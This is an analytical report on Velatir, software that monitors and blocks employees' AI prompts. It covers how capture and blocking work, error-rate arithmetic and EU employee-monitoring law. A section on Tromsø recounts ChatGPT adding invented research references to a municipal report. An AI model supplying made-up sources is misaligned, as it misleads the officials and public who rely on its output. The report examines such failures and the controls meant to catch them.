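| What it records | The tool and the computer | Prompts and replies | Prompts, replies, model and tokens |
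| Can block | No | Yes | Yes, but possibly only the reply |

The two numbers are closer than they look, because GitHub Copilot alone works in several code editors and a few products account for much of the AI use in offices. The 4,000 figure is also inconsistent in the June Chrome store text, which gives "4000+" near the top and "200+" further down. By August, the Firefox text had "4000+" in both places, so the "200+" was probably left over from an earlier version.

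A jump from 200 to 4,000 is easier to explain if many of the new entries are websites the extension can recognise but not necessarily read in full. It needs only the address to recognise a site, but to capture a prompt it has to find the message on the page or in the data the page sends, and this varies between sites. Perhaps Velatir has a general method that works on nearly all of them. Its documentation names 33 products, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Midjourney, and a buyer could expect those to work best. A buyer that relies on other products should send a test prompt through each one and check that Velatir records the text.

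The desktop client does not intercept applications outside the list, and it cannot intercept those that accept only their maker's own certificate. The device scan partly makes up for this. It can show, for example, that forty people have installed an AI application whose prompts the client cannot read. The company can then approve the application on other terms, tell staff to stop using it, or ask Velatir to add it to the list. It makes sense to run the scan before deciding whether to install the desktop client.

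None of the three methods covers private phones or home computers that the employer does not manage. If an employee photographs a document with a private phone and asks a chatbot about it, Velatir will have no record. The methods will also miss much of the AI that runs on other companies' servers, such as a supplier's tool that summarises a video meeting. Coverage of private browsing windows varies by browser.

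The client tests itself about every 30 seconds, and if something is wrong, it stops inspecting and lets everything through so that the applications keep working. Velatir's *Health checks* describes this as "fail-safe". Employees can keep using Copilot during a fault at Velatir, but the confidential contract could then be sent without inspection. A bank might prefer a fault to stop AI use until someone has repaired it.

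Velatir gives two different accounts of what happens if the client cannot reach its servers. According to its list of common questions, the client keeps intercepting traffic and stores the traces until the connection returns, without evaluating anything in the meantime. According to its description of the health checks, a failed connection turns inspection off, and AI activity may go unrecorded. Neither account includes any blocking. An IT department can at least see when the client has lost its connection, because the client reports its state to standard management tools.

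A count of AI use in Velatir's dashboard is therefore a minimum. If it shows 60 people using unapproved tools, at least 60 people are using them, assuming the records are accurate. If it shows none, staff may have stopped using these tools or moved to devices the company can't see. An anonymous survey would help to show which, and so would asking staff what they need that the approved tools don't provide.

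### One prompt, from the keyboard to the dashboard

The consultancy employee from the earlier example pastes the text of a client's contract into a chatbot in the browser. Velatir's extension is already active on the page, but Velatir says it captures nothing until the employee sends the message.

When an employee presses Enter, the extension captures the text, filters it and sends it to Velatir's servers, along with the employee's department if the company has turned that on. Velatir creates a trace for the prompt and another for the chatbot's answer, if there is one. It groups both under one session so that a reviewer can see the question next to its reply.

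Each Velatir agent evaluates the trace separately. Here, Gatekeeper and Data Protector would probably both flag a problem. Velatir then combines the findings with the company's settings, and the contract goes to the chatbot unless an Enforcer blocks it.

The trace is finally marked as completed or rejected. Velatir tells administrators that a test prompt from the desktop client should appear in the dashboard within a few seconds. A manager who opens the trace sees the service, each agent's findings and the outcome. The manager may not see the contract itself, because Velatir by default removes sensitive content before storing a session.

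If the employee had used Copilot in Word instead, the desktop client's proxy would have captured the prompt as it left the computer. The later steps are much the same, but blocking may happen at a different moment.

### Whether a blocked prompt has already reached the provider

Velatir consistently describes its browser extension as checking prompts before they reach the AI service. In the store listings, it promises to evaluate every prompt "before it's sent". On its page about Data Protector, it describes customer records being pasted into a prompt and blocked before they reach the outside service. This is technically plausible because the extension's script runs inside the page and can hold a message back until Velatir's servers respond.

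It is less clear how Velatir handles attachments. Some AI websites start uploading a file as soon as the user adds it, before the message is sent. Velatir mentions capturing prompts only when the user sends them. It may handle files separately, but a company worried about contracts should test with a document as well as with pasted text.

Descriptions of the desktop client conflict. Velatir writes that when an Enforcer blocks something, "a blocked response is replaced with a 403 before it reaches the application". A 403 is the standard web error for a forbidden request. This could mean that the proxy blocks the prompt before it leaves the computer and returns an error to the application. It could also mean that the proxy sends the prompt and then withholds the provider's answer. The employee sees the same error either way, but in the second case the contract is already on the provider's servers.

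The wording supports the latter reading, because there has to be a response before anything can replace it. Velatir's account of what the client records also supports it, describing a single trace that contains the prompt, the reply and the token counts. The provider must receive the prompt before it can reply, so if the client waits for the complete trace before requesting a decision, the decision comes too late to protect the contract.

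Some evidence suggests otherwise. Velatir's general description has separate traces for a prompt and its reply, so the client could submit the prompt and wait before forwarding it. The Data Protector page also makes no exception for desktop applications, but it describes the product in general, while the sentence about the 403 error describes this client specifically.

The strongest claim comes from a business partner, the Copenhagen company 2021.AI, which added Gatekeeper to GRACE, its platform for running and governing AI, in April 2026. According to *2021.AI and Velatir Announce Strategic Partnership* (2026), Gatekeeper controls every AI interaction "in real time, before any data is exchanged", and blocks unapproved services in the browser or an app.

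This could be true of Gatekeeper, which only has to identify the service the employee is trying to use. The proxy receives the server's name before the application sends any content. But Velatir says Gatekeeper evaluates traces, and a trace normally begins with a message. Data Protector has to read the prompt, so the claim cannot be assumed to hold for it. "Every" interaction is also too broad for desktop applications, because the client ignores those that are not on its list. The claim comes from a press release by two companies selling a joint product, which is weak evidence on a technical point.

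The answer may also depend on the customer's settings. According to Velatir's *Trace Lifecycle*, which still uses the terms of the older approval product, Velatir evaluates a trace immediately and returns a decision if the customer has set up a workflow. Otherwise, it queues the trace and replies only that it has received it, which doesn't tell the software on the computer to stop a prompt. The newer extension and desktop client may work differently, but a buyer should ask whether any setting still queues traces from them.

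The documents support a fairly confident conclusion that Velatir intends to stop text typed into a supported website before it is sent. For the desktop client, a buyer should assume that a blocked prompt may already have reached the provider until Velatir shows otherwise. Even then, the buyer would learn about the leak within seconds and could ask the provider to delete the data, but the block would not have prevented the leak, as most people would expect it to.

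A company can use a trial to test whether a blocked prompt still reaches the AI provider. Velatir recommends starting the desktop client with 10 to 50 users for two weeks, which is more than enough time for this test. The tester turns on blocking for one supported application, using an account the company manages, and sends a prompt containing invented bank details and an unusual phrase. After the error appears, the tester searches for the phrase in the account's history and in any logs the provider offers to administrators. If the phrase is there, the prompt reached the provider. If it isn't, the result is less conclusive, because some providers may not list a conversation that ended in an error. The company should then ask Velatir to demonstrate that its proxy forwarded nothing.

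## Setting rules that allow, block or escalate

Once Velatir has captured a prompt, the customer's rules determine whether it reaches the chatbot. Gatekeeper covers the use of unapproved chatbots, even for harmless questions, and Data Protector covers sensitive data, such as a client's bank details, even in approved chatbots.

Gatekeeper uses lists of approved and forbidden services. Customers can vary these lists between workspaces, which are divisions of their Velatir account that can match their departments, so marketing can have a tool that finance cannot. Gatekeeper flags any service it doesn't recognise. Velatir describes all these rules as applying to services and doesn't mention accounts. But an employee's private ChatGPT account uses the same website as the company's paid account, and the company's agreement with OpenAI covers only the company account. Since personal accounts remain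 common at work, a buyer should test whether Gatekeeper can distinguish them from company accounts.

Data Protector is a paid add-on that looks for three groups of content: passwords and access keys, information about people, and financial details such as card numbers and salaries. The customer turns each group on or off, and can treat health data more strictly than ordinary personal data. When the program was still called Data Protection, Velatir also listed intellectual property, including trade secrets and documents marked as restricted. The newer list leaves this out, although Velatir still promised to block source code in its August Firefox listing. The omission could matter a lot for the consultancy in the earlier example. Data Protector might still flag a contract, because contracts normally name the people who signed them, but three pages of confidential clauses with no names could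 pass.

Customers can fill such gaps with instructions, which are rules they write themselves for particular situations. The consultancy could write "the user is pasting text from a client's contract" and choose whether to allow, block or escalate. A reviewer who has decided one case can also save the decision as an instruction for later ones. Velatir matches instructions to prompts by meaning, so the consultancy's instruction should catch a contract that never uses the word "contract". Matching by meaning is also harder to predict than a list of forbidden words, and a general question about contract law might trigger the instruction.

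### From a finding to an outcome

Each Velatir agent ends its evaluation of a trace with one of three results, which Velatir calls intents: allow, block or escalate. What happens next depends on whether the customer has made that agent an Observer or an Enforcer. Velatir gives these outcomes:

| Role | Allow | Block | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Log | Log | Log |
| Enforcer | Log | Block | Notify connected channels |

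"Channels" are where reviewers receive messages, such as a Slack workspace. An Observer doesn't alert anyone, so its findings are useful only if someone reads them in the dashboard.

The table has no "warn" action, but Velatir's *Browser Extension* lists warning alongside blocking and allowing. In the Firefox listing, Velatir adds that "educational prompts" explain to employees why it flagged their text. It is unclear whether employees can dismiss a warning and send the text anyway. Velatir also doesn't explain what happens if Gatekeeper escalates a prompt that Data Protector blocks. The block should take precedence, and a trial can confirm whether it does.

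### Whether an escalated prompt waits for a decision

According to the table, an Enforcer that escalates only notifies people, so the chatbot's provider would already have the contract by the time a reviewer read the message. But elsewhere Velatir says it holds an escalated trace until a person has reviewed it. According to its description of Gatekeeper, requests to unknown services also wait for review, and in its overview of the agents, Velatir says an Enforcer can "require human approval before proceeding".

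Velatir probably now holds escalated prompts. The documentation index it published in April 2026 lists the page with the table but no separate page on escalation, so the escalation page, which describes prompts as waiting, appears to be newer. That page also gives each escalation a status (sent, acknowledged or resolved), which makes more sense if someone has to make a decision.

If a customer marks a type of content as highly critical, Data Protector escalates prompts that it would otherwise block. If escalated prompts wait for review, a person gets the final say on the most serious findings while Data Protector blocks the less serious ones outright, which is a little odd but workable. If escalation only sends a notification, the prompt still goes through, so marking passwords as highly critical makes them easier to leak. A tester can settle this in a few minutes by marking passwords as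 highly critical and sending an invented one.

Escalating a prompt makes the employee wait for a reviewer. For its older approval product, Velatir estimated that a human decision takes minutes to hours. An employee with a meeting in ten minutes won't wait that long, and Velatir gives no time limit for an escalated prompt that nobody reviews. Escalation therefore suits rare cases, and a company does better to decide common ones in advance and have the software allow or block them.

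### Approving an AI agent's email

The older product deals with actions by AI agents, where waiting is easier to justify because an action can be hard to undo. In its instructions for developers, Velatir uses a marketing email as the example:

1. The AI agent asks to run a function called "send_marketing_email". Its request contains the recipient, the newsletter template and the AI model's own explanation, which is that it is using the customer's preferences to adapt the content.
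2. Velatir gives the request the status "pending" and checks it against the company's policies. A policy based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, rates it as compliant, with medium risk and 95% confidence.
3. Velatir routes the request by its risk. As Velatir's *What Are Review Tasks?* describes the process, low-risk requests go through automatically and medium or high-risk ones go to a person.
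4. The marketing team approves the request five minutes after the agent made it, with the note "Consent verified, legitimate marketing purpose". The agent can now send the email.

If the reviewer had asked for a change, the agent would have revised the request and submitted a new one. Velatir's *What is MCP?*, which covers a version of the service for agents that use a common standard for connecting to tools, states that the server only manages approvals. The server never sends the email itself, so the developer must make sure the agent cannot send it without approval.

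The example also shows that a reviewer may have little information. The request names a template but does not include the finished email, so the reviewer cannot check it for false statements. The explanation comes from the same AI model whose action is under review. The request does not prove that the customer consented, so someone in marketing must have looked that up elsewhere or assumed it. A developer can add more information to a request, and should do so for anything important.

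The number of approvals is another problem, because the example has one recipient per request. At half a minute per approval, a newsletter to 5,000 customers would take the team about 42 hours to approve. Velatir allows an agent to group similar requests, and its *Understanding Channels* recommends the dashboard for approving many at once. It would be more sensible for a person to check the template and the recipient list once, and then let the agent send the emails.

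Similarly, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends pausing an agent only where human judgment changes the outcome, because reviewing every action "produces rubber-stamp approvals". This is a supplier's guidance, not an experiment, but the newsletter's arithmetic supports it.

Developers must also plan for reviewers who don't respond. Velatir sends a signal when a review times out, but none of its six statuses covers an expired request. For an email, the safe choice is to treat no answer as a refusal. The usage limits are a smaller problem. Velatir's kit checks for a decision every five seconds, which makes 720 requests an hour for each waiting approval, and the standard plan allowed 1,000. If every check counts, two approvals waiting at the same time would exceed the limit. Developers can avoid this by having Velatir notify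 their software when someone decides.

Velatir has removed these instructions from its documentation index, so a company that builds its own AI agents should ask whether approvals still work this way before relying on them.

### What small error rates do to 20,000 prompts

Velatir has published no accuracy figures for Data Protector in its documentation or browser-store listings. The 95% in the email example is the software's confidence in one assessment, not a measured error rate. Buyers can still use assumed figures to see what they need to find out.

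Suppose a company's staff send 20,000 prompts a day, and 200 of them (1%) contain something sensitive. Suppose also that Data Protector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 19,800. It would then raise 180 true alarms and 396 false ones, and miss 20 sensitive prompts. If the company escalates every alarm and each takes two minutes to review, reviewers would spend 19.2 hours a day on them, including 13.2 hours on false alarms.

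Fewer than a third of the alarms are right, even though the software makes few mistakes on any one prompt. The reason is that harmless prompts outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces a large number of errors. If *p* is the share of prompts that are sensitive, *c* the share of those that the software catches and *f* the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

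*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Leaks missed | Alarms that are right | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 180 | 396 | 20 | 31% | 19.2 |
| Catches 99% of sensitive prompts | 198 | 396 | 2 | 33% | 19.8 |
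| Wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest | 180 | 99 | 20 | 65% | 9.3 |
| Only 0.1% of prompts are sensitive | 18 | 400 | 2 | 4% | 13.9 |

Cutting the false alarms halves the reviewers' workload, while catching more leaks barely changes it. As the last row shows, nearly all alarms would be false at companies whose staff are already careful.

A single accuracy figure would not show all this. Under the original assumptions, the software would classify 97.9% of prompts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly. Buyers should therefore ask Velatir what share of sensitive prompts its software catches, what share of harmless ones it flags, and what kind of text was used to measure both.

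A company can also measure both itself. To estimate what share of sensitive prompts Data Protector catches, testers can send it 200 invented ones in the languages and styles that staff use. If it catches 180, the true rate for prompts like these is probably between 85% and 93%. Looking for missed leaks among real prompts is much slower, because in the example only about one in 1,000 unflagged prompts contains one. False alarms are easier to count, because someone only has to read a sample of the flagged prompts.

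### Observing first or blocking from the first day

Velatir generally advises starting every agent as an Observer for at least one to two weeks. It then recommends switching off rules that give false alarms before moving the most useful agents to Enforcer, beginning with the riskiest workspaces. New Data Protectors, however, start as Enforcers by default. Velatir tells customers to change this if they want to learn what the program catches before it blocks anything, but doesn't explain the default. Perhaps it assumes that a company paying extra for Data Protector wants to stop leaks immediately.

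In the example, Data Protector would let all 2,000 sensitive prompts through in ten working days as an Observer. As an Enforcer, it would stop 1,800 of them but wrongly interrupt staff 3,960 times. If each employee sends ten prompts a day, the company has 2,000 users, each of whom would be wrongly blocked about once a week. Many companies would accept that rate to protect passwords, but not to catch every mention of a customer's name.

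Velatir's settings allow a compromise, although each Data Protector has only one role at a time. A workspace can follow the company's default settings, use its own, or switch an agent off. The company could make Enforcer the default with only the rules for passwords and access keys turned on, since many of these have recognisable formats and staff rarely have a good reason to send them to a chatbot. A few trial workspaces could run Data Protector as an Observer with every rule turned on. After two weeks, the company would know which other rules were accurate enough to enforce, and it would have enforced the password and access key rules everywhere except in the trial workspaces.

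### Whether reviewers and warnings work

The calculation assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. If they approved one in ten of the 180 true alarms, the number of leaks would rise from 20 to 38. Some mistakes seem likely when two alarms in three are false, because a reviewer who has just approved several harmless prompts has reason to expect another. Velatir also removes sensitive content by default, so a reviewer may have to judge a prompt without seeing the part that caused the alarm.

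Time pressure makes the problem worse. An eight-hour day with 576 alarms averages 72 an hour, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 30. With two reviewers, 96 employees would still be waiting at the end of the day unless the reviewers hurried. The company would need a third reviewer or fewer alarms, and reducing the alarms is usually better. It can block passwords without review and only log the least serious findings, so that reviewers see only the cases that need judgment.

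A company can test its reviewers the same way it tests the software, by adding a few invented leaks to the queue each week and counting how many get approved. If the reviewers approve most of the leaks, the review step gives little protection, even if its records look complete.

There is less evidence on whether warnings and blocks change what staff do. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey showed that a written rule is not enough. Velatir's educational prompts could work better because they appear at the moment of the mistake, but the company has published no results for them. A fall in alarms would not prove that staff have learned what not to send, because they may be using AI on their phones instead.

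Workspaces let a company fairly compare departments with and without blocking. It could turn on blocking in a randomly chosen half of its departments a month before the rest. Besides alarms, it should compare how much each half uses the approved tools and survey both anonymously about whether they use AI on private devices.

### The invented sources in Tromsø

Velatir's favourite example of missing controls is a scandal in Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, where an official report cited research that did not exist. The municipality published the report for consultation on 18 February 2025 as the basis for a plan to close schools and kindergartens. Staff who trained teachers at the local university wanted to respond but could not find several of the works the report cited.

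They told the press, and journalists at the local newspaper iTromsø searched library catalogues and the national research register, according to Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) in *Skolen min*. The journalists also phoned researchers named in the report, who said that references and quotations in it did not exist. The newspaper published the story on 27 March, and the municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the report.

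PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), a review the municipality commissioned, gives the best account of how the sources got there. The project group encouraged its members to use AI for writing, and they mostly used ChatGPT through private accounts. They had it summarise an existing text about school sizes and then asked it for sources. ChatGPT added references to the text, and PwC lists seven that were invented.

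Several safeguards failed before publication. One reader left a comment in the working document asking whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody had overall responsibility for checking, and the group did not follow it up properly. Members told PwC they had started checking the reference list but never finished. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday for a presentation the following Monday. AI was not among the 21 project risks the group had listed at the start.

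Tromsø also had an AI policy, dated September 2024, that required staff to get their manager's approval before using AI tools and to check AI text before trusting it. The municipality announced the policy on its intranet but gave no training. PwC could not establish whether the policy already applied when the group used ChatGPT in this way.

The municipality at first refused to release its ChatGPT logs. After months of complaints from iTromsø and other newsrooms, the county governor decided that Norway's freedom of information law covers such logs. According to Giske and colleagues, the several hundred pages of logs showed that the project leader had told ChatGPT not to quality-check text and sources.

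Velatir's retelling is mostly right but exaggerates in places. *Beyond Compliance*, which Velatir wrote with Saidot, another company that sells AI governance software, claims that no human had verified any of the AI-generated text. PwC found that people had checked it, but carelessly and incompletely. It is also uncertain how much of the report ChatGPT wrote. iTromsø describes the report as "partly" generated in one place and entirely generated in another, while PwC describes a narrower use.

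PwC saw no sign that the invented sources changed the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools. The municipality paid for the review, and PwC did not independently verify what people told it, so this finding deserves some caution.

The effect on careers is easy to overstate too. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reported that the director responsible for schools left over the affair. The municipality's chief executive also resigned, but only in September, after new whistleblower reports. An account of another investigation, published by Norway's association for investigative journalism (SKUP, 2026), links that resignation to wider failings, including poor control of expensive projects.

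### Which rules could have caught them

Gatekeeper could have blocked ChatGPT if the group worked on computers with Velatir installed. But the municipality sometimes paid for ChatGPT accounts, and the project group encouraged AI use, so ChatGPT might well have been on the approved list. If ChatGPT had been blocked, the group could have used the free version of Microsoft Copilot that the municipality already had, and other chatbots can also invent references.

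Data Protector would almost certainly have let the prompts through, because a request for research on school sizes contains no passwords, bank details or personal data. The error was in the answer the municipality received.

Of the rule types Velatir documents, only an instruction could have addressed the actual problem. The municipality could have written one to escalate any prompt that asks for sources for an official document or tells the AI to skip quality control. But somebody would have had to think of this beforehand, and the project's list of risks left out AI. A reviewer might also have approved the prompt, since asking for sources is reasonable. To be useful, the instruction would have to flag the chatbot's reply, and the reviewer would have to look up every reference in it, which takes far longer than two minutes.

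In *The Tromsø AI Scandal*, Velatir offers "automated flags for potential hallucinations, missing citations, and generic content", and review points that staff cannot skip. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. Velatir's April 2026 documentation lists only Gatekeeper and Data Protection, and neither checks facts or references. The approval product would not have helped either, because people in Tromsø copied the text from a chatbot into a document themselves. Nothing in the documentation supports Velatir and Saidot's statement that a properly configured system would have prevented the project leader's instruction to ChatGPT.

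The journalists' experience shows why automatic flags would be difficult to build. They ran the report through ZeroGPT, a program that looks for AI-written text. It flagged nine of the 18 references as AI-generated but found little AI-written text in the rest of the report, although the logs later showed there was a lot. Giske and colleagues attribute the miss to ZeroGPT's weak Norwegian, which is a good reason to test Data Protector in the languages staff use.

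iTromsø then built its own detector from a language model, using an 800-word instruction and examples of AI text and of municipal documents from before 2020. The logs confirmed much of what it had flagged. But the newspaper gives no error rates, and it was careful to write only that passages resembled AI text. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not have been enough, because AI-written text can be true and a reference that AI supplied can be real.

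People exposed the sources by trying to find them. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 18 references could have checked them all in three hours. A company that publishes reports could require that check before publication and assign it to a named person, without buying any software. If the company uses Velatir, it could write an instruction that identifies which documents that person should look at first.

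Velatir could have been more useful to Tromsø afterwards. If it had recorded the group's conversations with ChatGPT, the municipality could have found out within a day or so how the invented sources got into the report. The county governor's decision would probably apply to such records too, so a Norwegian public body that buys Velatir should expect journalists to ask for them.

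## Monitoring staff lawfully and meeting the EU AI Act

Velatir's records of AI use also show what employees do at work. Employers in the EU may make such records, but the GDPR, national employment law and the AI Act all set conditions, most of which apply to the employer. Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. Velatir is normally its processor, which handles the data on the employer's instructions.

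### Purpose, legal basis and necessity

An employer should write down its purpose for monitoring staff before installing any tools, because every later step depends on it. "Stopping client data and passwords from reaching AI services that have no contract with us" is specific enough to test a feature against, while "understanding how staff use AI" is too vague. The GDPR also limits the reuse of data for incompatible purposes, so a company that collects records to prevent leaks cannot simply start using them in appraisals.

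The employer then needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent rarely works, because employees who depend on it for their salary cannot freely refuse. A private company usually relies on its legitimate interests. It has to name the interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and check that employees' interests and rights do not outweigh it.

Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks. According to the Danish chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the law firm Bird & Bird, an authority that deploys AI often needs a further basis in EU or national law, and that basis must be clearer the more the processing intrudes on people. A Danish municipality that buys Velatir therefore has more legal work than a consultancy does.

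Employers will find it harder to justify reading some prompts, such as those in which an employee might ask a chatbot about a diagnosis or for help with a letter to a trade union. The GDPR prohibits processing data about health or union membership unless an exception in Article 9 applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Employers can expect such prompts, since Velatir has listed diagnoses and prescription details among the things its software detects. An employer can reduce the problem by not storing the text and by giving staff an unmonitored way to use AI privately. It should still get legal advice on which exception covers checking the prompts.

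"Necessary" means that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose reasonably well. A company needs only the device scan to learn which AI applications are installed. It needs only a chatbot's address to keep staff off it, and an ordinary web filter can also block that address. Only protecting sensitive content requires software that reads prompts. Velatir's extension also reads the chatbot's replies, and a company whose stated purpose is to prevent leaks will struggle to explain why it needs them. It should ask Velatir whether it can turn off the reading of replies.

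### Impact assessment, notice and contract

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The EU data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines on these assessments give the example of a company that systematically monitors its employees' workstations and internet activity. Reading employees' prompts is similar enough that an employer should assume it needs an assessment. In December 2024 the French authority, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, which included regular screenshots of employees' computers. The lack of an impact assessment was one of the violations.

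The assessment describes the processing, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to employees and the measures to address those risks. The risks include false alarms, because each one the company escalates leads a reviewer to examine a harmless message.

Employers must also tell employees about the monitoring before it starts. The GDPR requires a notice that covers the purpose, the legal basis, who receives the data, how long the employer keeps it, and employees' rights, including the right to object. For Velatir, a useful notice would also state that the software sends prompts to an outside company and list which managers can see which data. The small icon in the desktop client does not give employees any of this information.

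A rule against unapproved AI tools does not count as notice that the employer reads prompts. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar point in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company that banned private use of its computers had read an employee's messages on a Yahoo Messenger account set up for customers, found private ones, and dismissed the employee. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told the employee in advance about the extent of the monitoring, or that it might read the messages themselves, and the European court found a violation of the right to private life.

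The contract with Velatir has to meet Article 28 of the GDPR. Among other things, Velatir must act only on the employer's instructions, keep the data secure, delete or return it when the contract ends, and get permission before using subcontractors. The last requirement matters because Velatir probably needs a language model to match prompts to rules by meaning, and the employer should know who runs it. The contract should also settle whether Velatir may use prompts to improve its software. Chambers notes that AI suppliers typically want to use customer data for such improvements, including to train models. A supplier that did so for its own purposes would become a controller and need its own legal basis.

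### How long to keep the records

The GDPR allows an employer to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. Customers that choose to store prompts and replies can set a retention period, after which Velatir deletes the content automatically. Velatir describes no such setting for the basic records it always keeps, such as which service was used and when.

Those records also need a retention limit. In 2024 the Italian data protection authority advised employers to keep the technical logs of staff email, such as senders, recipients and times, for no more than 21 days in normal circumstances. This limit is strict and rests partly on Italian employment law, but it shows that an authority can object to records that contain no message text.

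Velatir's audit logs record logins, changes to settings and each reviewer's decisions, and according to Velatir nobody can edit or delete them. This makes them better evidence, but they contain personal data about administrators and reviewers, so a buyer should ask when they expire. A company could keep individual records of AI use for about a month and only departmental totals after that.

### Notice in Denmark, agreement in Germany

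Suppose the consultancy from the earlier example has 200 employees in Odense and 40 in Hamburg, and wants to install Velatir in both offices.

In Denmark, employers may introduce control measures under their general right to manage the work. Collective agreements, which Chambers calls particularly significant in Danish law, limit this right. The main agreement on control measures was made in 2006 between the Confederation of Danish Employers and the trade union confederation LO, which has since merged into FH. Under it, a measure must have an objective business reason and a reasonable purpose, and the means must be proportionate to the aim. The measure must not offend employees' dignity or cause them a loss or more than minor inconvenience.

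The employer must tell employees at least six weeks before the measure starts, unless this would defeat the purpose or urgent operational reasons prevent it. A consultancy covered by the agreement that announced Velatir on 4 January 2027 could start using it on 15 February. A union can challenge the measure, but the employer does not need its consent first. The recommended two-week trial also involves monitoring real employees, so the six weeks' notice should come before it.

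In Hamburg, the consultancy would need the works council's agreement if its employees have elected one. Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the council a say in introducing and using technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to cover any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so promising never to look at individual records would not exempt the consultancy. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair. If the employer goes ahead without an agreement or a committee decision, the council can ask a court to stop it.

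In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in the browser through their own accounts. The court ruled this way largely because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts. With Velatir, the employer could see this. An employer in this position may therefore be able to permit ChatGPT without the council's agreement but need that agreement for software that monitors how staff use it. This was a first-instance decision in urgent proceedings, so other courts may rule differently.

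Negotiating a works agreement takes time, but it could specify who may see names, ban the use of the records in appraisals and set a deletion date. It cannot make excessive monitoring lawful, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must comply with the GDPR.

The AI Act does not replace these national rules. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets member states keep or adopt laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms that existing duties to inform and consult employees continue.

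### What authorities have said about encrypted traffic and prompts

The most useful guidance predates today's chatbots. It is a 2017 opinion on data processing at work by the group of EU data protection authorities then called the Article 29 Working Party. One of its examples is an employer that decrypts staff internet traffic to look for threats, using equipment that could also record everything employees do online. The authorities considered monitoring all online activity disproportionate. They recommended trying less intrusive methods first, blocking suspicious traffic instead of permanently logging it, and excluding sensitive sites such as online banking. They also suggested giving staff some unmonitored access, for example through a separate wireless network.

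The opinion also covers software that checks outgoing emails for confidential data, which is the closest comparison to Data Protector. The authorities wanted staff to know the rules the software uses to flag a message, and to see a warning before the email is sent so that they can cancel it.

Velatir's desktop client does fairly well by this standard because it intercepts traffic only from listed applications. Blocking a prompt without keeping its text also fits the authorities' preference for prevention. The Observer setting fits less well, since it records what employees do without warning them or stopping any leak. The advice to start every Velatir agent as an Observer makes technical sense. For data protection, though, the employer should keep that period short, mention it in the notice and study totals rather than individuals.

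In 2015, CNIL similarly accepted that employers may decrypt web traffic for security if they inform staff precisely, restrict administrators' access, keep few traces and delete alert data within six months. Neither document binds a Danish employer, and both predate 2018, when the GDPR began to apply.

Authorities have said less about employers reading AI prompts. Germany's data protection authorities advised in 2024 that employers should provide work accounts and devices for AI, so that staff do not have to use private ones. This supports steering employees towards approved tools, but it does not settle whether the employer may read what they type there. It is safest to assume that an authority would apply the same tests as for email. It might be stricter, because people often use a chatbot to think through something they would never send to a colleague.

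### Where Velatir can still read a prompt

For every trace, Velatir keeps the service used, whether the message was a prompt or a reply, the Velatir agents' assessments, the outcome, the time and the workspace. It stores the text and more detailed metadata only if the customer turns this on. This is a good default because someone who stole the database would learn that an employee had used a chatbot, but would not get, for example, a client's contract that the employee had pasted into it.

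The consultancy still sends the contract to an outside company, Velatir, for evaluation in order to keep it from another. A proper processor contract can make this lawful under the GDPR, but the client's own confidentiality terms may require permission for any outside supplier. The consultancy should check those terms before switching on Data Protector.

Customers that do store content can use their own encryption keys. The customer creates a public key and a matching private key. Velatir encrypts the stored text with the public key, and only the private key, which the customer keeps, can decrypt it. Velatir's claim that it cannot read stored content is plausible if the encryption works this way.

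The claim cannot cover evaluation, which needs readable text. An attacker who controlled the servers that evaluate prompts could copy the prompts on arrival, and customer-held keys would not prevent this. Velatir also promises that none of its employees can view a customer's data without authorisation. For text under evaluation, that promise depends on Velatir's internal access controls, which a buyer can ask an auditor to check.

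It is also unclear how long the text stays readable. Velatir says it removes sensitive content before storage, but it earlier described storing each trace first and evaluating it afterwards. Perhaps the text stays only in temporary memory, or the newer product works differently. The processor contract should state the maximum time in seconds or minutes.

The option to store content appears to apply to the whole organisation. If so, a company that needs the text from one department would have to collect it from every department, which would be hard to defend as necessary. The company must also decide who holds the private key. An IT manager who holds it alone could read colleagues' prompts unnoticed, so it would be better if using the key required two people, one of whom could be the data protection officer.

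### Whether the records are anonymous

FinTech Global reports that the platform anonymises and logs every AI interaction, while The Next Web reports that it shows which tools are in use "and by whom". If both statements are about employees' identities, they contradict each other.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Pseudonymous data has a number or code in place of the name. It remains personal data because someone with additional information can still identify the person. For example, if the dashboard shows "user 4817" and the IT department has a list that links 4817 to Anna Jensen, the record is pseudonymous.

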